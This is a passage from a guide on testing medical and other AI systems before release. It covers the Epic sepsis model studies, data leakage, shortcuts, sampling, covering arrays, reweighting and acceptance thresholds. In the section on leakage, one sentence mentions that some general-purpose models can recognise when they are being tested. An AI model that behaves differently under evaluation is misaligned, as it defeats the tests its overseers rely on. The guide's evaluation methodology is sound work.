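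Testers can check whether inputs have changed by training a simple classifier to distinguish the test inputs from a sample collected where the system is used. If it does much better than chance, the two sets differ. This check doesn't require known answers, such as diagnoses, but it also doesn't show whether the difference harms performance. To measure that, testers need cases with known answers from where the system is used, scored separately for each camera, site or group.

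One way to manage without those answers is to train several models and check how often they agree on the new inputs, on the theory that they agree less where they make more mistakes. *ODP-Bench* (2025), which compared such methods, found a rank correlation between this method's predictions and actual performance of 0.98 on microscope images of cells and 0.93 on a shifted set of everyday images. The method worked even though the original theory required the models' confidence to match their accuracy, and it no longer did. But a high rank correlation only means that the method puts results in roughly the right order, and a provider that has to show a sensitivity of 90% needs an estimate of the actual value.

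*Concept shift* is a change in P(*y* | *x*), so that the same input has a different correct answer. This often happens because people in the new setting define the answer differently. Comparing inputs will not reveal the shift. Testers can find it by having specialists from the place of use relabel a sample of the test cases without seeing the old labels, then checking whether the two sets of labels consistently disagree.

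### An external test of a sepsis model

Doctors disagree about which patients have sepsis and when it began. *Transforming sepsis management*, a review of AI in the field, lists the case definition among the factors that strongly influence a model's reported performance. Epic Systems, whose medical records software runs in more than half of US hospitals, released a sepsis warning model in 2018. The model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 and updates it several times an hour.

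In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published an independent test of Epic's sepsis prediction model. They compared the model's scores for nearly 40,000 stays at the university's hospitals in 2018 and 2019 with a definition of sepsis close to the one US health authorities use. Epic had reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, but the researchers measured 0.63, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. They counted any score of 6 or higher as an alert, a cut-off within Epic's recommended range. At that cut-off, the model raised alerts for 18% of hospitalised patients, but only 12% of the alerts were right and the model still missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis.

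According to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic replied that the researchers had skipped the tuning a hospital should do before using the model, and had picked a low cut-off that suits a rapid response team but not ordinary ward staff. Epic added that the model would probably have found 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed.

A higher cut-off would have reduced false alarms, but it would also have missed even more patients with sepsis, and it could not have raised the AUC. The 183 patients are a better defence, although they made up only about 7% of those with sepsis. Siwicki's *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research* reports on a separate study from MetroHealth, a health system in Cleveland, and Case Western Reserve University, which found that Epic's warnings led to faster antibiotics and better outcomes. Both findings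 can be true, since the value of a warning also depends on what staff do with it.

Much of the difference in AUC came from how Epic defined sepsis. Epic identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals use in different ways, and dated onset from the moment a clinician intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but that its definition was not the clinically meaningful one. Epic's figure was a fair estimate of how well the model predicted a bill for sepsis, but that was not what hospitals wanted to know.

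### Leakage and shortcuts

*Leakage* occurs when a model has information in the test that it would not have in use, or would get too late. Doctors who suspect sepsis order blood cultures and antibiotics. These orders go into the patient's record, where Epic's model got its data. Jenna Wiens, another Michigan researcher, suspected that the data partly reflected the doctors' suspicions, according to University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024).

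In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) tested a sepsis prediction model on 77,582 hospital stays from 2018 to 2020. They kept the model fixed and changed only which of its predictions they scored.

| Predictions counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, until the patient left hospital | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
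| Before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first sign that doctors were treating sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Once the doctors' actions were excluded, the model did no better than chance. Part of the drop may be because any model has less information early in a stay. Still, the last row is the relevant one for a hospital that wants an early warning. Testers can repeat this check with any system that makes predictions over time by working out the latest point at which an answer would still help, deleting everything recorded after it and scoring the system again.

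Leakage between training and test data can also inflate scores. If two photographs of the same mole end up on opposite sides of the split, a model can score well by recognising the mole. Splitting slides from one hospital can have the same effect, because they share a stain and a scanner. To check for leakage, researchers can divide the data again so that everything from one patient, or one hospital, falls on the same side, then retrain the model and compare scores. A large drop means that the original score depended on familiar patients or sites. With general-purpose models, the training data may include published test questions, and some models can recognise that they are being tested.

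A *shortcut* is a feature that predicts the right answer in the laboratory data but not in use. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a classic case, in which a model for assessing skin lesions relied heavily on surgical ink that doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. Photographs from general practice would have no ink. An ordinary test can't expose this problem, because the training and test pictures both contain ink. Using the ink can even raise the test score, since the doctor may have known things that the picture does not show. In that case, the model with the best possible score has to use the ink.

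Testers can look for shortcuts by changing one feature and leaving the rest alone. If adding ink to a photograph of a harmless mole changes the model's answer to "refer", the model is using the ink. Testers can also withhold information the task is supposed to require. *Modality Fault Lines* (2026), a study of models that handle text, video and sound together, calculates a "shortcut gap", the accuracy with the text alone minus the accuracy of random guessing. A model that answers questions about a video without receiving the video is getting its answers from the wording. Both methods work only for shortcuts that somebody has thought to test for.

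### Missing cases and misleading metrics

Epic released a second version of its model in 2022. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, the new version adopted Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition of sepsis. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems and found AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92, this time in line with the company's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86. The AUC fell by 0.01 to 0.03 when the study counted only predictions made before doctors showed signs of recognising sepsis. The first version scored between 0.65 and 0.84 on the same patients, but more than 100 organisations were still using it in August 2025.

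Some caution about the new figures is warranted because all four systems had tuned the model on their own patients beforehand. Staff were also acting on its alerts, which may prompt the cultures and antibiotics that are part of the definition of sepsis, though the rate of sepsis did not change after the switch. One health system needed a cut-off of 14 to catch 60% of cases and another needed 37, so a cut-off that works in one place may be badly wrong in another. The first version's performance also varied across the nine hospitals in one study. It did worse where patients had more sepsis, cancer and other illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

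The study also shows how excluding cases can make a result look better. The second version gives unreliable scores in a patient's first hour if no blood count is available, so on Epic's advice the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count. These were 10% to 30% of all sepsis cases, depending on the health system. At Michigan, where the share was highest, the 60% sensitivity applies only to the remaining 70% of cases. If the excluded patients count as missed, the model caught about 42% of all sepsis cases there. Wong and colleagues report the exclusions openly, which makes this calculation possible. A test report that doesn't account for every case from collection to final score should raise suspicion, as should a drop in prevalence along the way, such as the one at Michigan from 5.9% to 4.1%.

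Even a test that includes the right cases can measure the wrong thing. Epic's sepsis model produces a new score every 15 minutes, but researchers usually evaluate only the highest score from each hospital stay. Tuttle and colleagues found that the second version had an AUC of 0.86 by this method, with six false alerts for every correct one. When they instead checked each hour's prediction against whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every correct one. It fell to 0.53 when they also simulated the common practice of muting alerts for eight hours after the first.

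The hourly figures are closer to what a nurse would experience. But they may understate how well the model performs in hospitals that tune it, since Tuttle and colleagues tested the untuned version. Wong and colleagues, who also scored individual predictions, found AUCs of 0.75 to 0.85 over a twelve-hour period.

A metric can also track the real goal in the laboratory but stop tracking it elsewhere. Developers of language models often monitor perplexity, which falls as a model gets better at predicting text. In an experiment in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026), perplexity closely tracked the quality of a model's answers on familiar data (correlation −0.94). On unfamiliar data, the most accurate saved version of the model had one of the worst perplexities. Anyone who relies on a stand-in metric should therefore check it against the real goal on data from deployment.

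Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, collect 28 cases in which AI systems disappointed in use, and sort the causes under three names:

- *Proxy displacement* is the use of an easy metric in place of the real goal. Code generators that did well on programming tests still introduced security flaws in nearly 40% of their solutions.
- *Temporal collapse* is the mistaking of immediate results for lasting ones. Students may finish more exercises with a chatbot and learn no more from them.
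- *Distributional concealment* is the hiding of failures behind an average. One score for screening tenants obscured differences between racial groups.

A collection of failures cannot show how common failure is, but testers can use it as a list of things to check. Temporal collapse is the easiest to overlook, because a test that starts and ends on the same day cannot detect it.

### Models that tie in the laboratory

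The problems so far would affect any model trained and tested on the same flawed data. D'Amour and colleagues identified another problem, *underspecification*, in which a training process can produce many models that score equally well on the test but behave differently elsewhere. The developer can't use the test to choose among them, so which model goes on sale is partly luck.

In one study, researchers trained models repeatedly in the same way, changing only details that should not matter, such as the random seed, the number that determines a model's starting values. The models scored nearly the same on ordinary tests, but their scores differed on stress tests in every field studied: image recognition, medical imaging, language and health records. The stress tests included scoring subgroups separately, using data that differed from the training data, and altering single inputs.

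The sign of underspecification is that retrained models with similar laboratory scores differ widely on stress tests. If five retrained models all lose ten points of accuracy on pictures from a new camera, the training data probably lack something. If one loses nothing and another loses thirty, the data allowed a good solution, but the training process did not reliably find it. The developer can then choose the model that passes the stress tests, often without losing ordinary accuracy. But a provider that later retrains its system can't rely on an unchanged laboratory score as proof that the earlier stress-test results still apply.

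### When laboratory rankings hold

Researchers once had few realistic data sets for studying distribution shift, so they mostly added artificial noise to pictures or changed the backgrounds. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa et al., 2020) brought together ten data sets with shifts that occur in practice, including tissue slides from different hospitals, wildlife photographs from different cameras, and satellite images from different years and regions. On all ten, models trained in the standard way did substantially worse on the shifted data, and the special training methods available at the time did not close the gap. For example, a model that identified land use from satellite images was right 55% of the time in the Americas but 33% of the time in Africa.

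The sizes of those gaps are out of date because models have changed so much. WILDS is also not a representative sample of distribution shifts, because Koh and colleagues included only data sets on which performance dropped. They list several others on which it did not drop appreciably, such as data sets for recognising objects in images taken from cars in different places and for judging the sentiment of reviews by different users. A visible difference between laboratory and field conditions is a reason to test, but it does not always reduce performance.

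There is more encouraging evidence. Miller and colleagues trained over 3,000 models, from simple statistical classifiers to large neural networks, and measured the accuracy of each on familiar and on shifted data. On many pairs of data sets, the results lay almost exactly on a line:

Φ⁻¹(accuracy on Q) ≈ *a* × Φ⁻¹(accuracy on P) + *b*

The probit function, Φ⁻¹, stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. *R*², which is 1 for a perfect fit, was 0.997 for one set of everyday images and 0.984 for the satellite images. Changing the type of model, its settings or the amount of training data mostly moved a model along the line rather than off it.

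Accuracy usually fell on the shifted data, but the models that were more accurate in the laboratory were also more accurate there. A provider with two candidate models therefore has some reason to pick the one with the higher laboratory score. But the provider doesn't know *a* and *b*, so it cannot use that score to declare the accuracy that deployers can expect, which the AI Act requires it to do.

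The pattern also fails in some cases. On the tissue slides from WILDS, models that were 95% accurate at familiar hospitals ranged from about 50% (chance) to 95% at a new one. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove this variation, so random seeds do not fully explain it. The line also fit poorly for some kinds of artificial noise, and it fit wildlife camera images less well than satellite images. The lesion tool has to move between medical settings with different equipment, so its situation looks more like that of the tissue slides than that of the everyday images on which the line fits best.

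Higher laboratory accuracy can even go with lower accuracy elsewhere. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that this can happen when the training data contain wrong labels and many irrelevant features. A model can use the irrelevant features to fit the wrong labels, which barely reduces its accuracy until those features change. Shortcuts can have the same effect. Medical data often contain all of these problems, so a provider that picks the model with the highest laboratory accuracy could be picking the one that would perform worst in use.

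A good fit can also mislead. *Data Curation Matters* (2025), which examined the pattern in tabular data, warns that models trained on poorly prepared data can produce a spurious line. To check whether the line holds for its own product, a provider needs cases with known answers from the place of use, and with those it can measure performance there directly.

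## Choosing test conditions and cases that represent use

Even with access to the place of use, no provider can test every patient, camera and room, so it has to choose. A sensible procedure has six steps:

1. Turn the intended purpose into a list of factors that could affect performance.
2. Find out how often each condition occurs.
3. Mark rare conditions in which a mistake would do serious harm.
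4. Decide which combinations of conditions to test.
5. Draw the cases.
6. List what the test leaves out.

### What "representative" can mean

Article 10 of the AI Act requires test data to be sufficiently representative, but it doesn't define "representative". The word has at least four common meanings, which support different claims.

| Meaning | Cases in the test | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
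| Typical | A few ordinary cases | The system can do the task under normal conditions |
| Proportional | Cases in the same shares as in use | The system performs this well on average |
| Covering | Some cases from every listed condition | The system performs this well under each condition |
| Worst case | The hardest cases expected in use | The system performs at least this well elsewhere |

People infer much more from a sales demonstration than it proves, because it uses typical cases. A proportional sample gives the average performance that deployers can expect, but it contains few examples of rare conditions. If one photograph in 1,000 shows a certain condition, a random sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance of containing no such photograph.

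A covering sample deliberately includes rare conditions. Its overall average means little because it counts them as heavily as common ones. Passing a worst-case test suggests that the system can also handle easier cases, but only if the tester knows which cases are hardest.

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues treat measuring performance on representative data as a technical choice that also involves value judgements. In a proportional sample, for example, good results for a large group can offset bad results for a small one. Most providers need both an average and a result for each important condition. They can get both from one set of cases if they know which condition each case belongs to and how common that condition is in use.

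### Steps 1 to 3: listing the conditions of use

The provider starts from its statement of the system's intended purpose. It then lists anything that could change the system's answer or how people use that answer, under these headings: users, affected people, inputs, equipment, place, workload and foreseeable misuse.

GPs, nurses and assistants use the lesion tool on patients of all ages and skin tones. They photograph warts and scars as well as moles. Some practices own a *dermatoscope*, a handheld magnifier with its own light, while others use a phone or tablet. The room may have no natural light. Workload matters because a nurse with eight minutes per patient may not retake a blurred picture. Someone will also eventually use the tool on a rash.

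Developers easily overlook conditions they have never seen, so they should ask people who do the work. Choong, Greene and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Apples to Apples for AI Evaluations*, describe a way to do this, which they tried with 17 experts from US financial services. The experts used a short worksheet to describe each use of AI, along with its sector, users, intended outcomes, expected good and bad effects, and metrics. Users include indirect ones, such as a loan applicant who never touches the system. The discussions produced six uses, including drafting credit memos and supporting call centre staff.

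The researchers then had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, expand the six uses into 107 test scenarios. It first wrote titles and one-sentence descriptions, then the users, outcomes, risks and metrics, and finally a short story and an objective for the testers. Two researchers reviewed the scenarios by hand after each stage. This staged review is the part most worth copying, because a reviewer can reject an unrealistic scenario before the model adds more detail to it.

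The method has limits. The experts described only internal uses, in which customers don't deal with the AI directly. Choong and colleagues had not yet formally tested their checklist for judging whether a scenario is ready. They also generated about the same number of scenarios for each use, however common it is, so the 107 scenarios offer variety but a provider still has to find out how often each situation arises.

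For this second step, the provider can use logs, site visits and pilot data. Logs are cheap and cover long periods, but they contain only what somebody decided to record. Lin and colleagues describe this problem in the crash reports that makers of automated vehicles file with the US road safety regulator. Some companies can learn more about their crashes than others, several reports may concern the same crash, and the reports omit miles driven, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from them. Site visits reveal things that logs don't contain, for example that a nurse photographs patients in the corridor because the light is better there. In a pilot, a few practices can collect photographs before the tool gives anyone an answer.

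All three describe practice before release, which the tool may change. Once GPs have a quick way to check a mole, they may photograph moles they would previously have ignored, which would lower the share that are melanomas. Recording a range for each frequency is therefore safer than recording a single figure.

The choice of what to test should depend on how much harm an error could cause, as well as on how common a condition is. Melanomas with little or no dark pigment are rare, but they are easy to mistake for something harmless and dangerous to miss, so the provider should mark them for separate testing even if the pilot contained none. For each condition on the list, the provider can ask specialists what would happen to the patient if the system were wrong, and whether anyone would notice in time.

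### Operational design domains in automated driving

Automated driving has a well-developed form of these steps. An *operational design domain* (ODD) is the set of conditions in which a driving system's developers intend it to operate safely. ISO 34503 (International Organization for Standardization, 2023) provides a common way to write one. Developers describe scenery, such as road types and junctions; environmental conditions, such as rain, light and data connection; and moving elements, meaning other road users and the vehicle itself. They can include a condition, exclude it or allow it only in certain circumstances. For example, the ODD for a shuttle bus might include city streets, exclude snow and allow rain only when the bus is travelling below 30 km/h.

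This list is the driving version of step 1. For step 2, ISO distinguishes the ODD from the *target operational domain*, the real conditions where the vehicle will be deployed. Suppose the shuttle's route has fog on 20 mornings a year and its ODD excludes fog. The developer can improve the design, keep the shuttle in the depot on those mornings, or make sure it detects fog and stops safely. The ODD does not specify how common fog is, so the developer has to get that from local weather records.

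Developers build test scenarios by combining conditions from the ODD with the behaviour of other road users, such as a cyclist who turns across the shuttle's path at a wet junction. They can include the rare, harmful events from step 3 by choosing dangerous behaviour. ISO calls for scenarios inside the ODD, at its boundary and outside it, because people may try to use the system in conditions it was not designed for. It also requires comparing the finished set of scenarios with the ODD to find conditions that no scenario covers.

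In June 2026 a United Nations forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary of the draft rules, reports that manufacturers must define an operational design domain (the conditions in which the system is designed to operate) and argue in a "safety case" that they have validated the system well enough for its intended scope.

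Providers in other fields can borrow the idea. DERM, the skin cancer algorithm described earlier, in effect has an ODD, set by the list of patients and lesions for which clinics may not use it. Lin and colleagues regard the domain as part of any claim about performance, rather than a qualification to add afterwards. However, while a vehicle can measure rain, a lesion tool can't detect from a photograph that a doctor has already biopsied the mole, so a test outside that boundary has to include the staff who enforce it.

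### Step 4: choosing combinations

Conditions that are harmless separately can be harmful together, but testing combinations is difficult because there are so many. Testers must first divide continuous factors, such as brightness, into levels. If the provider of the lesion tool picks six factors with three levels each, there are 3⁶ = 729 combinations.

*Pairwise coverage* is a cheaper aim: every level of each factor must appear at least once with every level of each other factor. Six factors form 15 pairs, and each pair of factors has 3 × 3 = 9 combinations of levels, so there are 135 pairs of levels to cover. One test covers 15 of them. Nine tests would be enough if no pair ever repeated, but with six factors some repetition is unavoidable, and the true minimum is 12. Kokkala, Meagher and colleagues (2019), in *On the Structure of Small Strength-2 Covering Arrays*, list this value. Colbourn,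 Kéri and colleagues (2010), in *Covering and radius-covering arrays*, found by classifying the possibilities that no 11-test solution exists and that there are 13 essentially different solutions with 12. A table of such tests is a *covering array*. This one would suit the lesion tool:

| Test | Camera | Light | Skin tone | Body site | Age | Photographer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dermatoscope | Daylight | Medium | Trunk | 40–64 | GP |
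| 2 | Dermatoscope | Bright lamp | Light | Limb | Under 40 | GP |
| 3 | Phone | Daylight | Light | Trunk | Under 40 | Nurse |
| 4 | Phone | Bright lamp | Dark | Limb | 40–64 | Assistant |
| 5 | Phone | Dim room | Medium | Limb | 65+ | Nurse |
| 6 | Tablet | Bright lamp | Medium | Face | 40–64 | Nurse |
| 7 | Tablet | Dim room | Light | Trunk | 65+ | Assistant |
| 8 | Tablet | Daylight | Dark | Face | 65+ | GP |
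| 9 | Dermatoscope | Dim room | Dark | Face | Under 40 | Assistant |
| 10 | Dermatoscope | Bright lamp | Dark | Trunk | 65+ | Nurse |
| 11 | Phone | Dim room | Light | Face | 40–64 | GP |
| 12 | Tablet | Daylight | Medium | Limb | Under 40 | Assistant |

Each row needs many photographs because an image model can get one mole right and the next one wrong under identical conditions. In ordinary software, by contrast, a combination of inputs that triggers a fault usually triggers it every time. Testers who download a ready-made array should also check its size. Grömping warns in *Covering Arrays for Practitioners* that arrays in NIST's public library are sometimes substantially larger than the smallest known.

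The case for testing pairs comes from conventional software. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* summarises studies in which one or two factors caused most failures, and progressively fewer failures needed three or more. In a web server that Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009) discuss, roughly 40% of failures needed only a single value, and they knew of no fault in any application that needed seven factors. But LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing* cites estimates that pairwise tests could find anywhere from 50% to 97% of software faults, and describes a fault in a medical device that involved four conditions. NIST therefore recommends covering combinations of four to six factors. For the six factors above, Colbourn and colleagues give a way to cover every combination of four in 111 tests.

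The lesion tool's array includes phones in dim rooms, phones with dark skin, and dark skin in dim rooms, but no phone photograph of dark skin in a dim room, which may well be the hardest case for the tool. The six factors have 540 three-way combinations, and 12 tests can cover at most 240 of them, so testers should add the dangerous combinations from step 3 by hand. Pairwise coverage also doesn't help with a factor that nobody listed, or show how often any of the 12 rows would occur in practice.

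With AI models, testers may do better by looking first where other models have failed. *M3-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026) studied four fairly small models that answer questions about pictures. The pictures were damaged in five ways and the questions were misspelled or reformatted in five ways, each at four strengths. This made 400 combinations for each of 1,500 questions. In one case, a slight blur in the picture and a few wrong letters in the question did no harm separately, but together they changed a model's answer from "Black" to "Brown".

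For the two Qwen models in the study, 26% to 29% of the questions that survived every single change failed under at least one combination. Yet fewer than 0.6% of all the combined tests on those questions failed, so an average would have looked excellent. Wan and Wang then compared ways of choosing 25 tests per question:

| Choice of 25 tests | Vulnerable questions found (Qwen models) |
|---|---|
| Pairwise covering arrays | 53–57% |
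| Strongest changes first | 65–68% |
| Combinations that most often defeated other models | about 80% |

Of the questions that passed all 25 combinations at maximum strength, 11% to 14% failed under some other combination. This is direct evidence that a system can pass the worst case and still fail under milder conditions. The percentages may not carry over to larger models, and the changes were artificial, but the result gives providers a good reason to keep records of where earlier versions failed.

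Testers can also predict the results of some combinations instead of running them. If a model is right on 90% of blurred pictures and 80% of dim ones, and the two effects are independent, it should be right on 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of pictures that are both. A measured result far from 72% means the effects interact. In *TestifAI*, Arif, Botoeva and Hartung (2026) trained a statistical model on the results of single changes and pairs, then used it to predict results for three and four changes together. The aggregate error was under 7%, and the method needed 60% to 80% fewer runs of the model under test. The error for a particular combination can be large even when the aggregate error is small, so such predictions are better for deciding where to test next than for showing that a dangerous combination is safe.

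### Step 5: drawing the cases

In a *simple random sample*, every case in the population has the same chance of selection. Apart from chance variation, each type of case appears in the same proportion as in the population, so the sample's average needs no correction. Taking every eligible patient over a fixed period comes close to a random sample and is easier to organise in a GP practice. Both methods produce few rare cases.

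To draw a *stratified sample*, testers divide the population into *strata*, which are subsets of cases that share a condition, such as one type of camera. They draw a set number of cases from each stratum and measure each stratum separately. Setting the number guarantees enough phone photographs even if they are uncommon in the population.

An *enriched sample* contains extra cases of a kind that matters, usually ones where the condition is present. The source of these cases matters because melanomas from a cancer clinic, for example, may be larger and more advanced than those a GP sees, and so easier to recognise. It is better to add melanomas that were first seen as doubtful moles in general practice. Including only clear melanomas and clearly harmless moles inflates both sensitivity and specificity.

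Photographs from the same practice tend to resemble one another, so they carry less information than the same number from different practices. If each practice supplies *m* photographs and *ρ* is the correlation between results from the same practice, then *n* photographs are worth about

*n* ÷ [1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*]

independent ones. With an invented *ρ* of 0.05, 1,000 photographs from 20 practices are worth about 290. The same number from 100 practices would be worth about 690. Recruiting another practice is more trouble than collecting more photographs at one that already takes part, but it usually buys more.

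Developers who train and test on the same collection must also decide how to split it. They can split by patient or by site to guard against leakage, but only a split by site shows how the system performs at new practices. In *temporal validation*, developers split by date, training the model on cases up to a certain day and testing it on later ones to mimic a real release. This can expose the effects of new cameras or changed referral rules, which a random split would spread evenly across the training and test sets. Developers can combine these splits, for example by testing only on later cases from practices that supplied no training data.

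External validation is usually stronger than any split. The provider should fix the model and the cut-off before anyone looks at the new data, and should use several sites because a single hospital's cases may be unusually easy or hard. If deployers are supposed to tune the cut-off locally, as the hospitals using Epic's sepsis model did, the test must reproduce that tuning, and the cases used for it must not count towards the score. External data can still be unrepresentative. Testing the lesion tool at a second dermatology clinic in another country would be external validation, but the provider would learn little about how the tool performs in general practice.

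### Reweighting to the mix in use

When the test sample has a different mix of conditions from the place of use, the provider can often correct the average. If *s*ₖ is the sensitivity in stratum *k* and *w*ₖ is that stratum's share of true cases in use, the expected sensitivity is

*S* = Σ *w*ₖ × *s*ₖ

Suppose the lesion tool flags 432 of 450 melanomas in dermatoscope images (96%) and 43 of 50 in phone photographs (86%). These figures and those below are invented. The clinic's mix is 90% dermatoscope images and 10% phone photographs, while the mix in general practice is 30% and 70%:

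- clinic: 0.90 × 96% + 0.10 × 86% = 95%
- general practice: 0.30 × 96% + 0.70 × 86% = 89%

The tool is the same in both places, and only the mix of cameras differs. Testers get the same answer by weighting each case by its stratum's share in use divided by its share in the test. Each phone photograph then counts 0.70 ÷ 0.10 = 7 times and each dermatoscope image a third of a time. In the notation of the previous section, this estimates the expected error in use from laboratory cases:

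R(*f*, Q) = Σ P(*x*, *y*) × [Q(*x*, *y*) ÷ P(*x*, *y*)] × ℓ(*f*(*x*), *y*)

The formula fails if a kind of case occurs in use but never in the laboratory, because P is then zero. For example, if the test contains no tablet photographs, no weighting can correct for their absence.

Sensitivity is an average over true cases, so the weights must be shares of the photographs that show melanoma, not of all photographs. If GPs use the dermatoscope when a mole worries them, phones might account for 70% of all photographs but only 50% of those that show melanoma. The expected sensitivity would then be 91%. For specificity, the weights must be shares of the photographs that don't show melanoma.

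Weighting by camera corrects only for the camera, so it also assumes that cases within a stratum are alike in both places. Trained clinic staff probably take better phone photographs than a hurried nurse does, in which case both 86% and 89% are too high for general practice.

Reweighting can also leave very little precision. The approximate 95% interval is

*S* ± 1.96 × √[Σ *w*ₖ² × *s*ₖ(1 − *s*ₖ) ÷ *n*ₖ]

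where *n*ₖ is the number of true cases in the stratum. For the clinic's mix, the interval runs from 93% to 97%. For general practice it runs from 82% to 96%, because most of the estimate rests on 50 phone photographs. If the same 500 melanomas had included 350 phone photographs, it would have been 86% to 92%. A provider that knows the mix in advance should therefore collect cases in roughly that mix and use reweighting for small adjustments.

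If the provider is uncertain about the mix of cameras, it can calculate a range. Expected sensitivity falls from 91% to 87% as the share of melanoma pictures taken with phones rises from 50% to 90%. The provider should also publish the figure for each camera, since a practice that owns only phones should expect 86%, not the average of 89%.

### Reference labels

Test cases need correct labels as well as careful selection. Doctors biopsy few of the moles that the lesion tool doesn't flag, so researchers can overlook melanomas it missed. Suppose a tool flags 80 of 100 melanomas, and doctors biopsy every flagged lesion but only 5 of the 20 melanomas it missed. Researchers would then find only 85 melanomas and calculate a sensitivity of 80 ÷ 85 = 94%, when the true figure is 80%. To avoid this, they can follow up all patients for long enough to detect missed cancers. If that costs too much, they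 can have specialists examine a random sample of the unflagged lesions and weight the results to account for the sampling.

Even occasional labelling errors greatly distort test scores when true cases are rare. If 1,000 photographs include 20 melanomas and specialists wrongly label 1% of the harmless lesions as melanoma, the labels will include about 10 false melanomas as well as the 20 real ones. A perfect tool would flag only the real ones, so its measured sensitivity would be about 67%. It is therefore worth having at least two specialists label each case separately, without seeing the tool's answer, and a third settle disagreements. How often they disagree also gives a rough idea of how reliable the final score is.

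In some fields, testers never find out the true answer. Choong and colleagues give the example of banks' reports of suspicious transactions, which are hard to link to what law enforcement later finds. Similarly, lenders never learn whether an applicant they turned down would have repaid. A panel of experts can label such cases, but the test then measures agreement with the panel, and the provider should say so.

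### Synthetic data and simulation

Synthetic cases are created or altered by a program, and a simulation also imitates the surroundings. They are reasonable where real cases would be too rare, dangerous or private to collect. Testers of automated driving can hardly avoid them, since severe crashes are so rare that a statistical comparison would take hundreds of millions of miles, as Lin and colleagues note. The new global rules require manufacturers to combine simulation, track tests and trials on real roads, according to UN News, and virtual test tools must meet strict credibility criteria.

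A simulation can't show how often a condition occurs in real use, because whoever builds it sets the frequencies. Simulated cases are also a poor substitute for people missing from the real data. An image generator trained on clinic photographs will mostly produce similar pictures, and darkening the skin in a picture does not show how a melanoma would look on dark skin.

Testers should first check that an alteration leaves the correct answer unchanged. Wan and Wang had two people read 300 questions altered with typing errors, and both judged that all 300 kept their meaning, so a wrong answer to one of these questions is a real mistake by the model. This check doesn't establish whether users make those typing errors, or how often.

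The more important check is whether the system behaves the same way on simulated and real cases. The provider of the lesion tool could photograph 100 melanomas with both a dermatoscope and a phone, then turn the dermatoscope images into simulated phone photographs. If the tool misses 14 melanomas in the real phone photographs but only 5 in the simulated ones, the simulation is too easy. Even if the totals match, testers need to compare the results case by case to see whether the tool missed mostly the same lesions. They should also repeat failed runs to check whether the failures were due to chance. When Wan and Wang did so for the Qwen models, about 90% of the failures recurred, while under 1% of the matched passing runs failed when repeated.

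A successful check of a simulation against reality applies only to the conditions it covered. A driving simulator that matches reality in light rain may still be inaccurate in storms. For the same reason, providers should report simulated results separately instead of combining them with real cases in one score.

### Step 6: listing what the test leaves out

By this point the provider will have merged some levels, dropped some factors and left most combinations untested. Some practices will have declined to take part, and some cases will lack a usable label. The provider should list these omissions, with the reason for each and a guess at its effect. For example, the practices that declined may be the busiest, where photographs are worst.

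Part of this list can be a calculation. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) defines a measure for comparing two data sets. Applied to pairs of conditions in a pilot and a test set, it is

missing share = (pairs in the pilot that the test set lacks) ÷ (all pairs in the pilot)

If the lesion tool's pilot contained 120 of the 135 possible pairs and the test set lacks 18 of those, the missing share is 15%. A list of the 18 pairs is more useful than the percentage, because some will matter far more than others. For each one, the provider can collect more cases, narrow the intended purpose to exclude the pair, or disclose the gap in the instructions for use. A practice with many dark-skinned patients and only a phone to photograph them with would then know, before buying the tool, that nobody had tested it on photographs like theirs.

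## Setting metrics and acceptance thresholds before the test

Once the provider has chosen its test cases, it has to decide what result counts as a pass. Article 9(8) of the AI Act requires the provider to define metrics and thresholds before testing, but doesn't supply any. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues break the decision into four choices: which metrics to use, how to balance them, how to measure them and where to set the threshold. Each choice involves a judgement about which mistakes people should have to put up with, even though all four look technical.

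### Value judgements in the four choices

Choosing a metric means deciding which errors count and how much. Accuracy gives a missed melanoma the same weight as an unnecessary referral, though a miss can kill the patient. A developer can correct this by multiplying the penalty for each miss by a factor *U*. Suppose the lesion tool is tested on 1,000 photographs, 20 of which show melanomas. It misses 2 melanomas and raises 196 false alarms. At a lower cut-off, it misses 1 and raises 294. (All figures for the tool in this section are invented.) The lower cut-off has the smaller total penalty only if *U* is above 98, so somebody has to decide whether finding one more melanoma justifies 98 more unnecessary referrals.

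Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues warn that any use of *U* assumes that a patient's death and the efficiency of a health service belong on one scale, which is ethically controversial. But a provider that refuses to pick a value for *U* still has to pick a cut-off, which implies a value for *U*.

It may be worth measuring more than errors. *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems Under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2025) recommends choosing performance criteria according to the risks they affect. Response time would then be a criterion for an AI system in a connected car, where a late answer can cause harm, but not for a system whose delays are harmless.

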